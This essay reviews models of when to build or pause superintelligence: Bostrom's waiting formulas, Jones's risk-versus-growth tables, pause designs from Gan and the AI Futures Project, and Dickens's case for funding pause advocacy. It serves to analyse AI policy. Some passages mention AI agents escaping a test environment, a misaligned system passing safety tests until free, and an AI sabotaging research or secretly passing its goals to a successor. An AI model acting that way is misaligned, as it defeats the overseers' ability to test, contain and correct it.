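- r measures how fast safety work reduces the risk. If it removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm. For 10% a year, r is about 0.105.

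If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people gain nothing by waiting. With a 20% risk and 10% progress a year, the expression is 1.07 and its logarithm is 0.071. Dividing that by 0.105 gives a wait of 0.67 years, or about 8 months. Raising the risk to 50% lengthens the wait to 9.4 years. But if progress is also only 1% a year, the expression is 0.72, so people should launch at once.

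| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Wait at 5% initial risk | At 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in the top right cell, but his formula gives 31.)

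Slow progress favours launching immediately, for the same reason as in the break-even rule. At a 50% risk, 1% progress removes half a percentage point of risk in the first year. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and launching would have saved half of them, so waiting a year loses 1.25 points and gains only half a point. Later years are even less worthwhile, because each one removes slightly less risk than the one before. With 10% progress, the first year removes five points of risk for the same 1.25-point loss, so waiting is well worthwhile.

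Waits are also short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. They are longest when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for.

The formula also gives the risk at which people should stop waiting. At 10% progress, that risk is about 19%, whether the initial risk was 20% or 95%. People who followed this model would launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, because by then another year of waiting would do them more harm than good. At 50% progress, they would wait until the risk fell to about 3%.

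### Too many deaths in the model

These waits are probably much too short. At an annual death rate of 1/40, about 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the real number. The error comes from assuming that the risk of death is the same at every age. The risk is low for the young and high for the old, so an average of 40 years left to live does not mean that one person in 40 dies each year.

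This hardly affects the choice between now and never, which depends on total life expectancy, but it makes a short delay look over three times as harmful as it is. If m₀ is set to the actual death rate, 0.0075, the 8-month wait in the 20% case becomes about 11 years, and people launch when the risk has fallen to 6%. The true wait is slightly shorter, perhaps 10 years, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

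With a 50% risk and 1% progress, launching immediately is also no longer best. The first year of delay still lowers the risk by half a percentage point, while the harm from waiting is now equivalent to only 0.375 points.

Replacing the figure of 1,400 years with a million would barely shorten the wait, because 1,400 years is already far longer than an ordinary life. But if a successful launch gave people only 60 more years, the wait would grow from 8 months to nearly 11 years, even at Bostrom's inflated death rate.

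### Discounting, caution and the worse off

The timing model values a year of life equally whenever it comes, but many economists would discount later years. At 3% annually, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400 years then count as 33, and the 40 years without superintelligence as 18. This lowers the maximum acceptable risk, when the alternative is never launching, from 97% to 44%.

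Bostrom adds further refinements, and each row of this table includes the ones above it.

| Model | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait |
| 3% annual discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

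Discounting lengthens the wait because the benefits lie mostly in the distant future, while the danger is immediate. A better life after launch shortens the wait, because people miss out on it until then. If the improvement is large enough, discounting shortens the wait too.

Risk aversion matters because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a standard formula in which a life of *x* years is worth *x* to the power of 0.74, an exponent he takes from health economics. Doubling a life's length then makes it worth only 1.67 times as much, so people should refuse the coin flip. But a life 35 times as long is still worth about 14 times as much. This is rather mild risk aversion, and someone who thinks 1,400 years would be only two or three times as good as 40 should be willing to wait far longer.

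The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy 25-year-old can wait ten years with little chance of dying first, but many 80-year-olds cannot. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong and less time to wait for better odds. A policymaker who gives extra weight to the worse off should therefore want a shorter delay than one who treats everyone alike. Poor countries have younger populations, which weakens this argument somewhat, but their people still have fewer years left on average.

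The argument depends on what makes someone badly off. If a person who reaches 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best delay becomes significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks long lives seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, old people highly value staying alive. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

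### How much risk growth can justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks a similar question about wealth in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. In his model, society should use the AI if the welfare it brings, multiplied by the chance of survival, exceeds the welfare people would have without it.

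The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income is worth about the same to a person however rich they already are, society should accept a risk of up to 35%. Jones thinks it is more realistic to assume that the value falls faster, so that there is a limit to how good even infinite income could make life. The table shows the largest acceptable risk for different values of γ, a number that is close to 1 in the first row and higher when extra income loses its value faster.

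| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the lower two rows, wealth justifies only a small risk. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. This multiple grows as they get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. Extra years of life do not lose value in this way, so halving the death rate, which would raise the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, raises the acceptable risk to more than one in four. Bostrom's model gave a similar threshold, 33%, when superintelligence added 20 years to the 40 years people already expected to live.

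The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mostly on superintelligence producing medical advances that greatly extend people's lives. Someone who expects it to make people rich but not to make them live much longer should accept a risk of perhaps 2–5%, well below the probability of catastrophe that many people who work on AI estimate.

In a simpler version of the model, the risk builds up for as long as society uses the AI. With the most favourable assumption about money and a 1% annual risk, it is best to use the AI for 40 years. People have a two-in-three chance of surviving that long, and are 55 times richer if they do. With a 2% annual risk, it is best to stop immediately. Jones made up both percentages to illustrate the point, so anyone who cites his models for a particular level of acceptable risk is relying on numbers nobody knows to within a factor of two.

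Jones also considers future generations, and finds that if AI halves the death rate and people barely discount the future, a 90% risk of extinction can be worth taking. A simpler example shows why caring about the future need not favour caution. If every generation would live twice as long with AI, giving it up forever forfeits half of all possible life, so a 50% chance of extinction is no worse. This reasoning applies to giving AI up permanently but not to delaying it, since a delay loses only the extra life AI would have provided during the wait.

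Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes instead that AI is coming and asks what people should pay to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual income per person of about $85,000. Faced with a death rate of around 0.3% during the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP.

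In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next ten years. Half of that risk is unavoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Jones calculates that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on the problem every year for a decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. On average the best amount was 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was zero or close to it, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These calculations give no weight to future generations.

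These numbers are about spending, so they don't support delay. A year's delay would make people wait longer for cures, which safety research need not do. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 0.75% of the population in that year cost $75,000 per person. Someone whose p(doom) is 1% could consistently want the government to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI safety and still oppose a one-year pause.

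### Killing some people so that others live longer

In all of these models, a 10% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Bostrom explains in footnote 21 that p(doom) could stand for the fraction of humanity expected to die at launch.

One reader replied online with an example in which a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, so this scores the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Most people would find it horrifying to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the gamble is worse, because the 240 million survivors in the first case could have descendants.

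Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He built the later models to include some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not. Killing 97% and rewarding 3% would also violate equality of outcomes, which some people care about.

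The reader answered that the problem remains at lower numbers. At 10% progress, for example, people in the timing model launch at a risk of about 19%, which in the model is equivalent to killing 1.5 billion people so that the other 6.5 billion can live much longer. Bostrom's appeal to equality is also rather weak, since it would be strange to think a catastrophe less bad because it left no survivors. The distinction between killing people and exposing them to a risk is more promising, but it is not part of the models. Jones acknowledges in his conclusion that many people do not see the two kinds of risk as equivalent, and that taking this seriously could lower the risks he finds acceptable.

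### What people want besides a long life

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that most people care about many things besides their own lifespan. He cares about future generations, for instance, and the calculation leaves this preference out even though he is alive now. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. He finds it reckless that the models can favour an immediate launch at a risk of 95%, as the first timing model does when waiting makes superintelligence no safer. He also faults Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

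A person-affecting view can take these preferences into account. If people now alive want humanity to continue, extinction harms them by frustrating that wish, apart from any loss to the unborn. The disagreement is then about how strong the wish is. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic pointed out that governments plan nuclear waste storage centuries ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on such things than on their current citizens, and often leave large debts to the next generation. Both observations seem right, and they suggest that people care somewhat about the distant future, but not nearly as much as Bostrom's 2003 argument would require.

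Even moderate concern for humanity's future can justify a much longer wait. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people who want only to live longer do best to wait 9.4 years. They then have an expected lifespan of about 910 years and a 19% risk of extinction. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that lifespan for humanity's future, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%. The first extra year shortens their expected lifespan by little more than one year, because the added safety nearly makes up for the deaths during the wait. Later years shorten it by more, up to about 14 years for the twentieth year of the wait.

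Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom answer objections to the reckless conclusion by saying he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom indeed does not claim that the person-affecting view is the whole truth. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views. Philosophers ordinarily do this, and his subtitle states the restriction. But a reader who remembers the comparison with surgery and forgets the restriction will come away with a much stronger conclusion than the models support.

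Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". Nobody can choose the launch date, and a clumsy attempt to postpone it could do harm in other ways. He prefaces the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with advice not to fixate on the specific numbers. If he has to give practical advice, it is to move quickly towards the necessary capabilities and be ready to pause briefly before full deployment. He bases this on a more detailed model in which safety work goes fastest once the system exists.

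### Whether the choice is now or never

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Soares and Yudkowsky reject the idea that people must either gamble on AI now or give up its benefits forever. They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, but they want to take the time to do it properly. They accept that if superintelligence were going to save people's lives, some would die because of a delay, but they think it would instead kill those people along with everyone else.

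This is a fair criticism of the model in which people either launch immediately or never launch, but not of the timing model, which allows any delay. Under the timing model, very pessimistic people should usually wait a long time. With a 95% risk and 10% progress, for example, the wait is 15.5 years even at Bostrom's inflated death rate. So most of the disagreement is about how dangerous superintelligence is, and the person-affecting view divides the two sides less than it first appears to.

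Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that sick and old people have better options than superintelligence. Biomedical research could produce treatments such as gene therapies and cancer vaccines, and AI systems built only for particular scientific tasks could speed it up. People who die in the meantime could have their brains preserved until medicine could revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure.

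If any of this worked, fewer people would die while waiting. If better medicine halved the death rate, that alone would lengthen the wait on Bostrom's formula from 8 months to 6.6 years in the case with a 20% risk and 10% progress. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a much longer delay. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, since this wait would involve no more risk of death than waiting less than 10 years does now.

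He is less hopeful that such treatments will arrive in time. Progress against ageing has been slow, and most new medicines need long trials before they reach many people. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods can preserve a brain well enough for later revival, but hardly anyone signs up for them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not estimate how likely revival is, and nobody has revived a preserved person. Brain preservation could still be a better choice for a dying person who is convinced that superintelligence will kill everyone, but it would do little for the millions who die each year without it.

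Waiting could also become more dangerous. Bostrom thinks AI systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise the death rate than lower it, by helping people make biological weapons or by provoking a major war. Doubling the death rate in his model shortens the best wait, at a 50% risk with 10% progress, from 9.4 years to 4.3. Anyone who wants a long delay for the sake of people now alive therefore has a strong reason to support medical research and to control the AI systems that already exist.

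## How much safety a delay buys

Bostrom's waiting times depend heavily on how quickly safety work reduces the remaining risk. He tried rates from 1% to 90% a year, because nobody knows the true rate. That rate depends on what people do with the extra time, whether they get it before or after the dangerous system exists, and whether anyone else keeps developing such systems in the meantime.

### What people could do with the time

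The most obvious use of a delay is alignment research. Researchers are trying to train AI systems to have the goals their makers intend, and to work out a system's goals by examining its internal workings. AI can do a growing share of this research, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that the time available still matters even if AIs do nearly all of it. At each stage, someone has to make the next generation of AI safe before a company builds it.

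A delay also allows time for testing, which can show that a system is too dangerous to release even if it doesn't make the system safer. Companies could strengthen their security so that rivals cannot steal a dangerous model. Governments could train inspectors, pass laws and negotiate with each other, all of which they usually do more slowly than companies improve AI.

A pause does not guarantee any of this. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research to make AI more capable. Gan assumes that the company learns about safety at 2.16 times the usual rate if it stops the capability research and gives the freed computing power to safety, but at half the usual rate if it uses all its computing power to serve customers. A year's pause could therefore produce over four times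 as much safety knowledge in the first case as in the second, even though capability research stops in both.

### When to stop waiting

In 2021, Binder published a simple rule for when to launch a superintelligence if all that matters is the chance of reaching a good future. This is the chance that no other catastrophe happens first, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting lowers one and raises the other, so people should wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the background hazard:

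annual growth in the chance of a safe launch = annual risk of extinction from other causes

Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of causing extinction, safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, which far outweighs the 0.1% risk from other dangers. The gains shrink as the launch risk falls, and the best time to launch is after about 29 years, when that risk is about 1%. If other dangers carry a 1% risk a year, the best time is after 8 years, at a launch risk of about 9%.

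Binder's rule can lead to long waits because it leaves out the ordinary deaths that dominate Bostrom's calculation. Under the same rule, a government that fears destruction in a war might put its own background hazard at 1% and launch at a risk of 9%, even though humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could then do harm, because that government might launch before a more patient developer had reduced the risk further.

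### How a delay could raise the risk

The background hazard is hard to estimate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's figures to put the existential risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change at about 0.003% a year. Ord's estimates for dangers from future technologies, such as engineered pandemics, are much higher. They add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. The paper calls these dangers the strongest reason to hurry, since a safe superintelligence might control them. But spread evenly over the century, 8% is about 0.08% a year. A one-year delay that cut AI risk by even a tenth of a percentage point would more than offset that, unless these dangers are concentrated in the next few years.

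Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model, which a pause stops, from the danger of using the existing model, which continues. Gan's main scenario covers the 18 months between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause that begins in the last two months of this period raises the total risk, because the existing model is already very dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. Withdrawing the model as well would avoid this problem, but its owner would lose the income from it.

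Computing power and better algorithms can also build up during a pause, making AI improve very suddenly when the pause ends. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Kokotajlo, compares unused computing power to "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. But companies can also use the extra computing power for safety. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that waits a year needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow its original development path, and can spend more of the rest on safety. This works only if someone stops companies from resuming at full speed.

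Bostrom lists many other ways for a pause to backfire. Research might move underground or to less cautious countries. If a pause exempts national security, work might shift to the armed forces, where fewer outsiders can check it and interest in destructive uses is greater. Campaigning for a pause might convince governments that AI is the key to power, and so intensify the race.

Timing also matters politically, because if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. If campaigners issue warnings and no catastrophe follows, they may lose credibility. Badly designed rules might keep companies busy with paperwork that makes nobody safer. Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign could have good effects, such as more money for safety research. He gives no probabilities for any of these outcomes, so his list is a reason to design a pause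 carefully but does not show that a typical pause would do harm.

### Estimates of what a year is worth

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Delay helps much more in an example from the AI Futures Project. The group supposes that the risk of AI takeover is 75% if AI development proceeds at full speed through the 18 months described above. It thinks American companies could slow down by about a year at most and still stay ahead of China, and that slowing down that much might lower the risk to 40%.

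The estimates of one point and 35 points disagree less than they seem to, because the lower one is for an ordinary year of mostly human research and the higher one is for a year when AI does much of the work. But neither rests on measurement, since nobody can observe the probability of a takeover or how far a year of research reduces it. According to Amodei, safety researchers can get much more done with current AI models than they could with earlier ones. Gan thinks this is a reason for optimism but does not give regulators a number they can use. The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment is evidence that companies cannot yet reliably control even current systems, but it does not show how fast companies are getting better at it either.

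Gan calculates that the fall from 75% to 40% would require each month of safety research to remove 8.3% of all later danger, if the delay is a 12-month pause at the start of the 18 months. The table applies Gan's formula to other starting risks and to less productive research.

| Risk without a delay | Percentage points removed by a year's delay | If research is half as productive | If research is a tenth as productive |
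|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 | 17.8 | 2.9 |
| 25% | 14.9 | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 6.2 | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

For people now alive, a year's delay has to cut the risk by roughly 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. Most of the reductions in the table are well above that. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5–10%. At that level, the delay is clearly worthwhile if research is half as productive as in the forecasters' example, but doubtful if it is a tenth as productive. Nobody has evidence that rules out either case.

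The table is also based on the assumption that what researchers learn from weaker systems still works on stronger ones. In another of Gan's calculations, a year's pause with extra safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If half the knowledge becomes useless as AI improves, the same pause cuts the risk only to about 31%.

Unproductive safety research would also make some laws unworkable. Gan considers a government that promises to keep the danger below a fixed level each month, as the AI Futures Project proposes, and to delay AI by no more than a year. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the example, the government can't keep both promises, whatever rule it adopts.

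People who cannot estimate these quantities sometimes use a rule of thumb. In an online exchange, one participant said that people who care only about the present generation might want to slow AI down only if each year of delay removes more than one percentage point of extinction risk. He objected that following this rule consistently would probably cause extinction within a century, because a 1% annual risk compounds to 63% over 100 years. Another participant replied that people do not have to keep taking such gambles, since superintelligence is the main case where they must choose between longer lives and human control of the future.

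The reply seems right. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, someone following the rule stops waiting when the risk reaches 10%, and takes that risk once. This is a frightening gamble, but it differs from accepting 1% forever. The same participant thought the rule would make little practical difference. Even under it, he believed a delay of about ten years was probably worthwhile, with people using controlled AI at roughly the level of top human experts in the meantime. He put the chance of the world making anything like that much effort at about 7%.

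### Before or after the system exists

Bostrom's simpler models treat every year of safety work alike. A later model divides time into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody can yet build the powerful AI that matters most, so researchers have to study weaker systems that may work differently. Phase 2 begins when a developer could deploy that powerful AI but has not yet done so widely. Researchers can then look for faults in the system itself and use its abilities to speed up their work.

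He expects very rapid progress for the first weeks or months of Phase 2, and fairly rapid progress for about another year. After that the easier problems run out. Progress returns to something like its Phase 1 rate for several years and then becomes very slow.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20%, that ordinary research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, and that the first six months with the finished system remove half of it. A year's delay in Phase 1 would then cut the risk from 20% to 19%, while a six-month pause in Phase 2 would cut it to 10%.

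Bostrom finds that, across a wide range of assumptions, the best pause in Phase 2 lasts months or a few years. If people can also choose the length of Phase 1, shortening it is often best, because they reach the productive period sooner and fewer of them die waiting.

He then adds safety tests. Here nobody knows how dangerous the system is when Phase 2 begins, and the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers test the system each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and its chance of failing a test equals its risk at that moment. By the first test, the average estimate has fallen from 50% to 40%. Passing lowers the estimate to 24%, and failing raises it to 64%.

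Developers who test the system during the pause can launch early if it keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing, which does more good than fixing the length of the pause in advance. The tests in the model are crude and usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

A more serious weakness is the model's assumption that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. A misaligned superintelligence might recognise a test and behave well until it was free. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, developers would learn nothing from a pass but could still become more confident.

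### Whether Phase 2 is too late

The AI Futures Project agrees with Bostrom that late delays are especially valuable, because smarter AI can help with alignment and because moving too quickly is most dangerous at that stage. But it wants the slowdown to start much earlier than just before deployment. It is confident that companies should slow down sharply once they reach roughly the Automated Coder stage, when they would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up using AI. Some of its members think slowing down today would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly.

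Their main worry about waiting to slow down is that the slowdown might never happen. A government could change its mind, or experts might not agree that AI had passed a dangerous milestone until it had passed several more. An AI that does most of the research could also sabotage it, or secretly give the next model its own goals. An early slowdown would at least give governments some practice.

Gan's results also favour an earlier start. A year's pause helps most if it starts at the beginning of the 18 months, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Starting in month 9 is best only if productivity triples and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless, and even then the final risk is 27% instead of 30%. However, the 18 months begin with AI that can already automate software engineering, so these results provide little evidence about a pause several years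 before that.

Bostrom's plan requires a developer to hold back a finished superintelligence while competitors catch up. He admits that the current leader is only a few months ahead. The plan also requires the developer to keep the system contained while studying it, which OpenAI failed to do with much weaker agents. Haggstrom classes Bostrom's paper as accelerationism, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One reader of the online version expects people to quote the slogan without the qualifications, as vague support for going faster.

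The advice to go slowly once AGI exists is much easier to defend than the advice to build it quickly. Hurrying to build AGI (Phase 1) leaves less time to create the laws, inspectors and agreements that could make a pause before full deployment (Phase 2) possible. Bostrom's model leaves out this drawback because its decision-maker can always stop.

### Who stops

The value of a pause also depends on who takes part. The times in the table are the AI Futures Project's estimates, except the one for a single company, which is a rough figure based on Bostrom's description of current leads.

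| Who stops | Time it might buy | Main advantage | Likely ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company | A few months | Needs no law and ends when a rival catches up | Too short to make much difference |
| The United States | About a year | Binds every American company | China catches up, or research moves to the military |
| The United States, China and others | Years, perhaps decades | No participant falls behind by obeying | Secret cheating, or a ban that nobody can lift |

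Suppose the risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A six-month pause by one company then reduces the risk by 2.6 percentage points, a one-year national pause by 5, and a five-year international pause by about 20. Attempting the international pause is better than a guaranteed national one if the attempt has more than about a one-in-four chance of success. If failure would add two points of risk, perhaps by making governments more suspicious of each other, the required chance rises to nearly one in three. These figures overstate the benefit of the company and national pauses, because they assume that nobody else builds anything dangerous in the meantime.

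Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and is unlikely to become permanent. If the case for caution were very clear, the next company in the race might agree to pause too. A government moratorium could last longer but might bring bureaucracy and military control. He thinks a moratorium that came from a mass movement against AI would be more likely to outlast its usefulness than one that officials adopted for practical reasons.

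An international ban without military exemptions could avoid some of these problems, but its enforcers might acquire dangerous amounts of power. If enforcement were weak, AI research might continue only in secret programmes and in the countries least willing to cooperate.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens if one country stops and its rival does not. The rival starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. Some national rules, such as a monthly limit on risk and a requirement to use older models for AI research, lower the danger from the leader's own AI but raise the danger to the world. In Gan's scenario, both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when the rival can catch up and have very capable systems of its own.

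This complicates the view that late delays are worth the most, since it suggests that they may be worth the most only when rivals stop too. The AI Futures Project partly answers this by arguing that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and may steal them. If the American companies used the time to improve their security, their lead might even grow.

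The AI Futures Project prefers an international plan, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports its proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040. In the group's scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not intervene. Instead, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI is about as capable as top human experts, and resume in 2040. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "We're not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits. This schedule may be too slow, because group members' median forecasts for the Automated Coder stage range from 2027 to 2030, so AI could reach that stage before the two countries reach an agreement.

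Even if both countries agreed to a pause, it might become less stable over time. If they stop improving AI but keep building data centres, a country that cheats later has more computing power, so it can catch up faster and leave the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. Preventing cheating therefore requires more monitoring as the pause goes on, and after 18.9 months this costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

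These figures depend on assumed national interests and costs, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a serious problem for a pause meant to last five years. Joint safety research would help by making cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. In Gan's example, it extends the limit to 25.5 months.

### Pauses without end and pauses with conditions

Barnett warned in 2023 that a temporary pause could become indefinite. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Because an AI might hide its intentions, he doubted that anyone could prove a system safe even after decades, so a government that insisted on proof might never lift a pause. Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium was initially set for three months but became part of a permanent phase-out.

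He also thought enforcement would become harder every year. The price of computing power has tended to halve every two to three years, so even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, they would return to their old price within about a decade. If better algorithms also halved the computing power needed every nine months, the cost of training a given system would return to its old level in about two years. Eventually small groups could build dangerous AI, and stopping them might take a global police state.

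Another contributor to the same debate replied that governments could also ban research on better chips and algorithms, and would then have to monitor laboratories and large data centres but not every citizen. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance of an indefinite halt at more than 1% but probably less than 10%, because it would be so hard to make everyone stop and stay stopped. This estimate is compatible with the lower end of Barnett's range, since a ban could last well over ten years and still end.

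The contributor who answered Barnett preferred a conditional pause, in which a company must stop when its AI reaches a specified level of danger. One trigger might be an AI that could complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help, with 80% reliability. The company could resume once it had good evidence that it had dealt with the risk. By the time such a pause began, researchers would have more capable systems to study and governments would have clearer evidence of danger, so the pause might last longer. Companies would also resist less, because they wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing. However, an unconditional pause would be easier to explain and harder to game.

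Since 2023, frontier AI companies have adopted written safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment if a company's safeguards are inadequate. Many of these conditions use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, so each company decides for itself whether the conditions have been met.

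No government has yet imposed the kind of pause that Barnett feared, but proposals for conditional pauses have become more specific. The AI Futures Project suggests limiting each company to about a 1% existential risk per month, as estimated by outside assessors. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that governments specify a threshold at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, and slow companies down only if they cross it. It recommends preparing now, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

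## How much delay a person or a donation can buy

Few people can delay superintelligence directly. Most can only change the chance that a company or government delays it. If that chance stays near zero whatever they do, their effort is wasted, even if superintelligence is very dangerous.

### When one more contribution matters

Michael Dickens, who reviewed the AI safety field in 2025 for the think tank Rethink Priorities, has published the clearest case for donating to pause campaigns. He compares preventing extinction to an election, where one vote matters only if the result would otherwise be a tie. Similarly, one donation matters only if the total would otherwise fall just short of what is needed.

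Suppose preventing a catastrophe will cost between $10 million and $100 billion, and each tenfold step in this range is equally likely to contain the true cost. If others spend $1 billion, another $10 million has about a one-in-1,000 chance of raising the total to the amount needed. If others spend $100 million, the same gift has about a one-in-100 chance, which is why donors look for neglected work. But if the true cost is known to be close to $100 billion, the gift achieves nothing in either case.

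Dickens built a rough model of this kind in 2024. His median guess was that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that people would spend $1 billion, but he was so unsure of both numbers that a donation still had some chance of being decisive. With his inputs, which he calls made up, a dollar did about three times as much good in policy as in technical research. Slightly more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000. Research came out ahead if researchers had close to an even chance of solving alignment without government help. He had chosen policy before he built the model, and he says he would have changed the inputs if the result had favored research, so the model helps explain his view but is weak evidence for it.

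### The "least-bad" plan

Dickens puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 50%. He wants a global ban on developing superintelligence until someone proves it safe, but doesn't expect one. He also doesn't expect milder regulations to work or researchers to solve alignment in time. If people survive, he thinks it will be through luck, perhaps because alignment turns out to be easy or a frightening accident changes politicians' minds. He calls pause advocacy the "least-bad" plan and admits he has no strong argument for ranking it above the others.

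Dickens's review contains better arguments for advocacy in general. Quick estimates suggested that work on getting safety ideas adopted received less than a tenth as much money as research. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran a lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, estimated from LinkedIn data that there were three governance researchers for every advocate. Research also takes a long time to influence policy, and Dickens thinks AI will probably arrive before it can. He sees some hope in politics, because regulation is popular with the public and California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, which only the governor's veto stopped. That is decent evidence that a state can regulate AI, but a global ban would be much harder to win.

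Advocacy could also backfire. Dickens thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warnings about AI helped motivate Sam Altman to start OpenAI, and that this greatly increased the danger. He concludes that advocates should stress how risky AI is rather than how important it is. Some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default. He doesn't understand why they believe this and says he may be missing something. He spent three months on the review and has no background in policy.

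In late 2025 he decided to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns and employs a lobbyist. He thought it did important things that nobody else was doing. In May 2025, for example, it had asked supporters to write to Congress against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. He also thought a pause would give people more time to work on how AI will treat animals.

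### How much others spend

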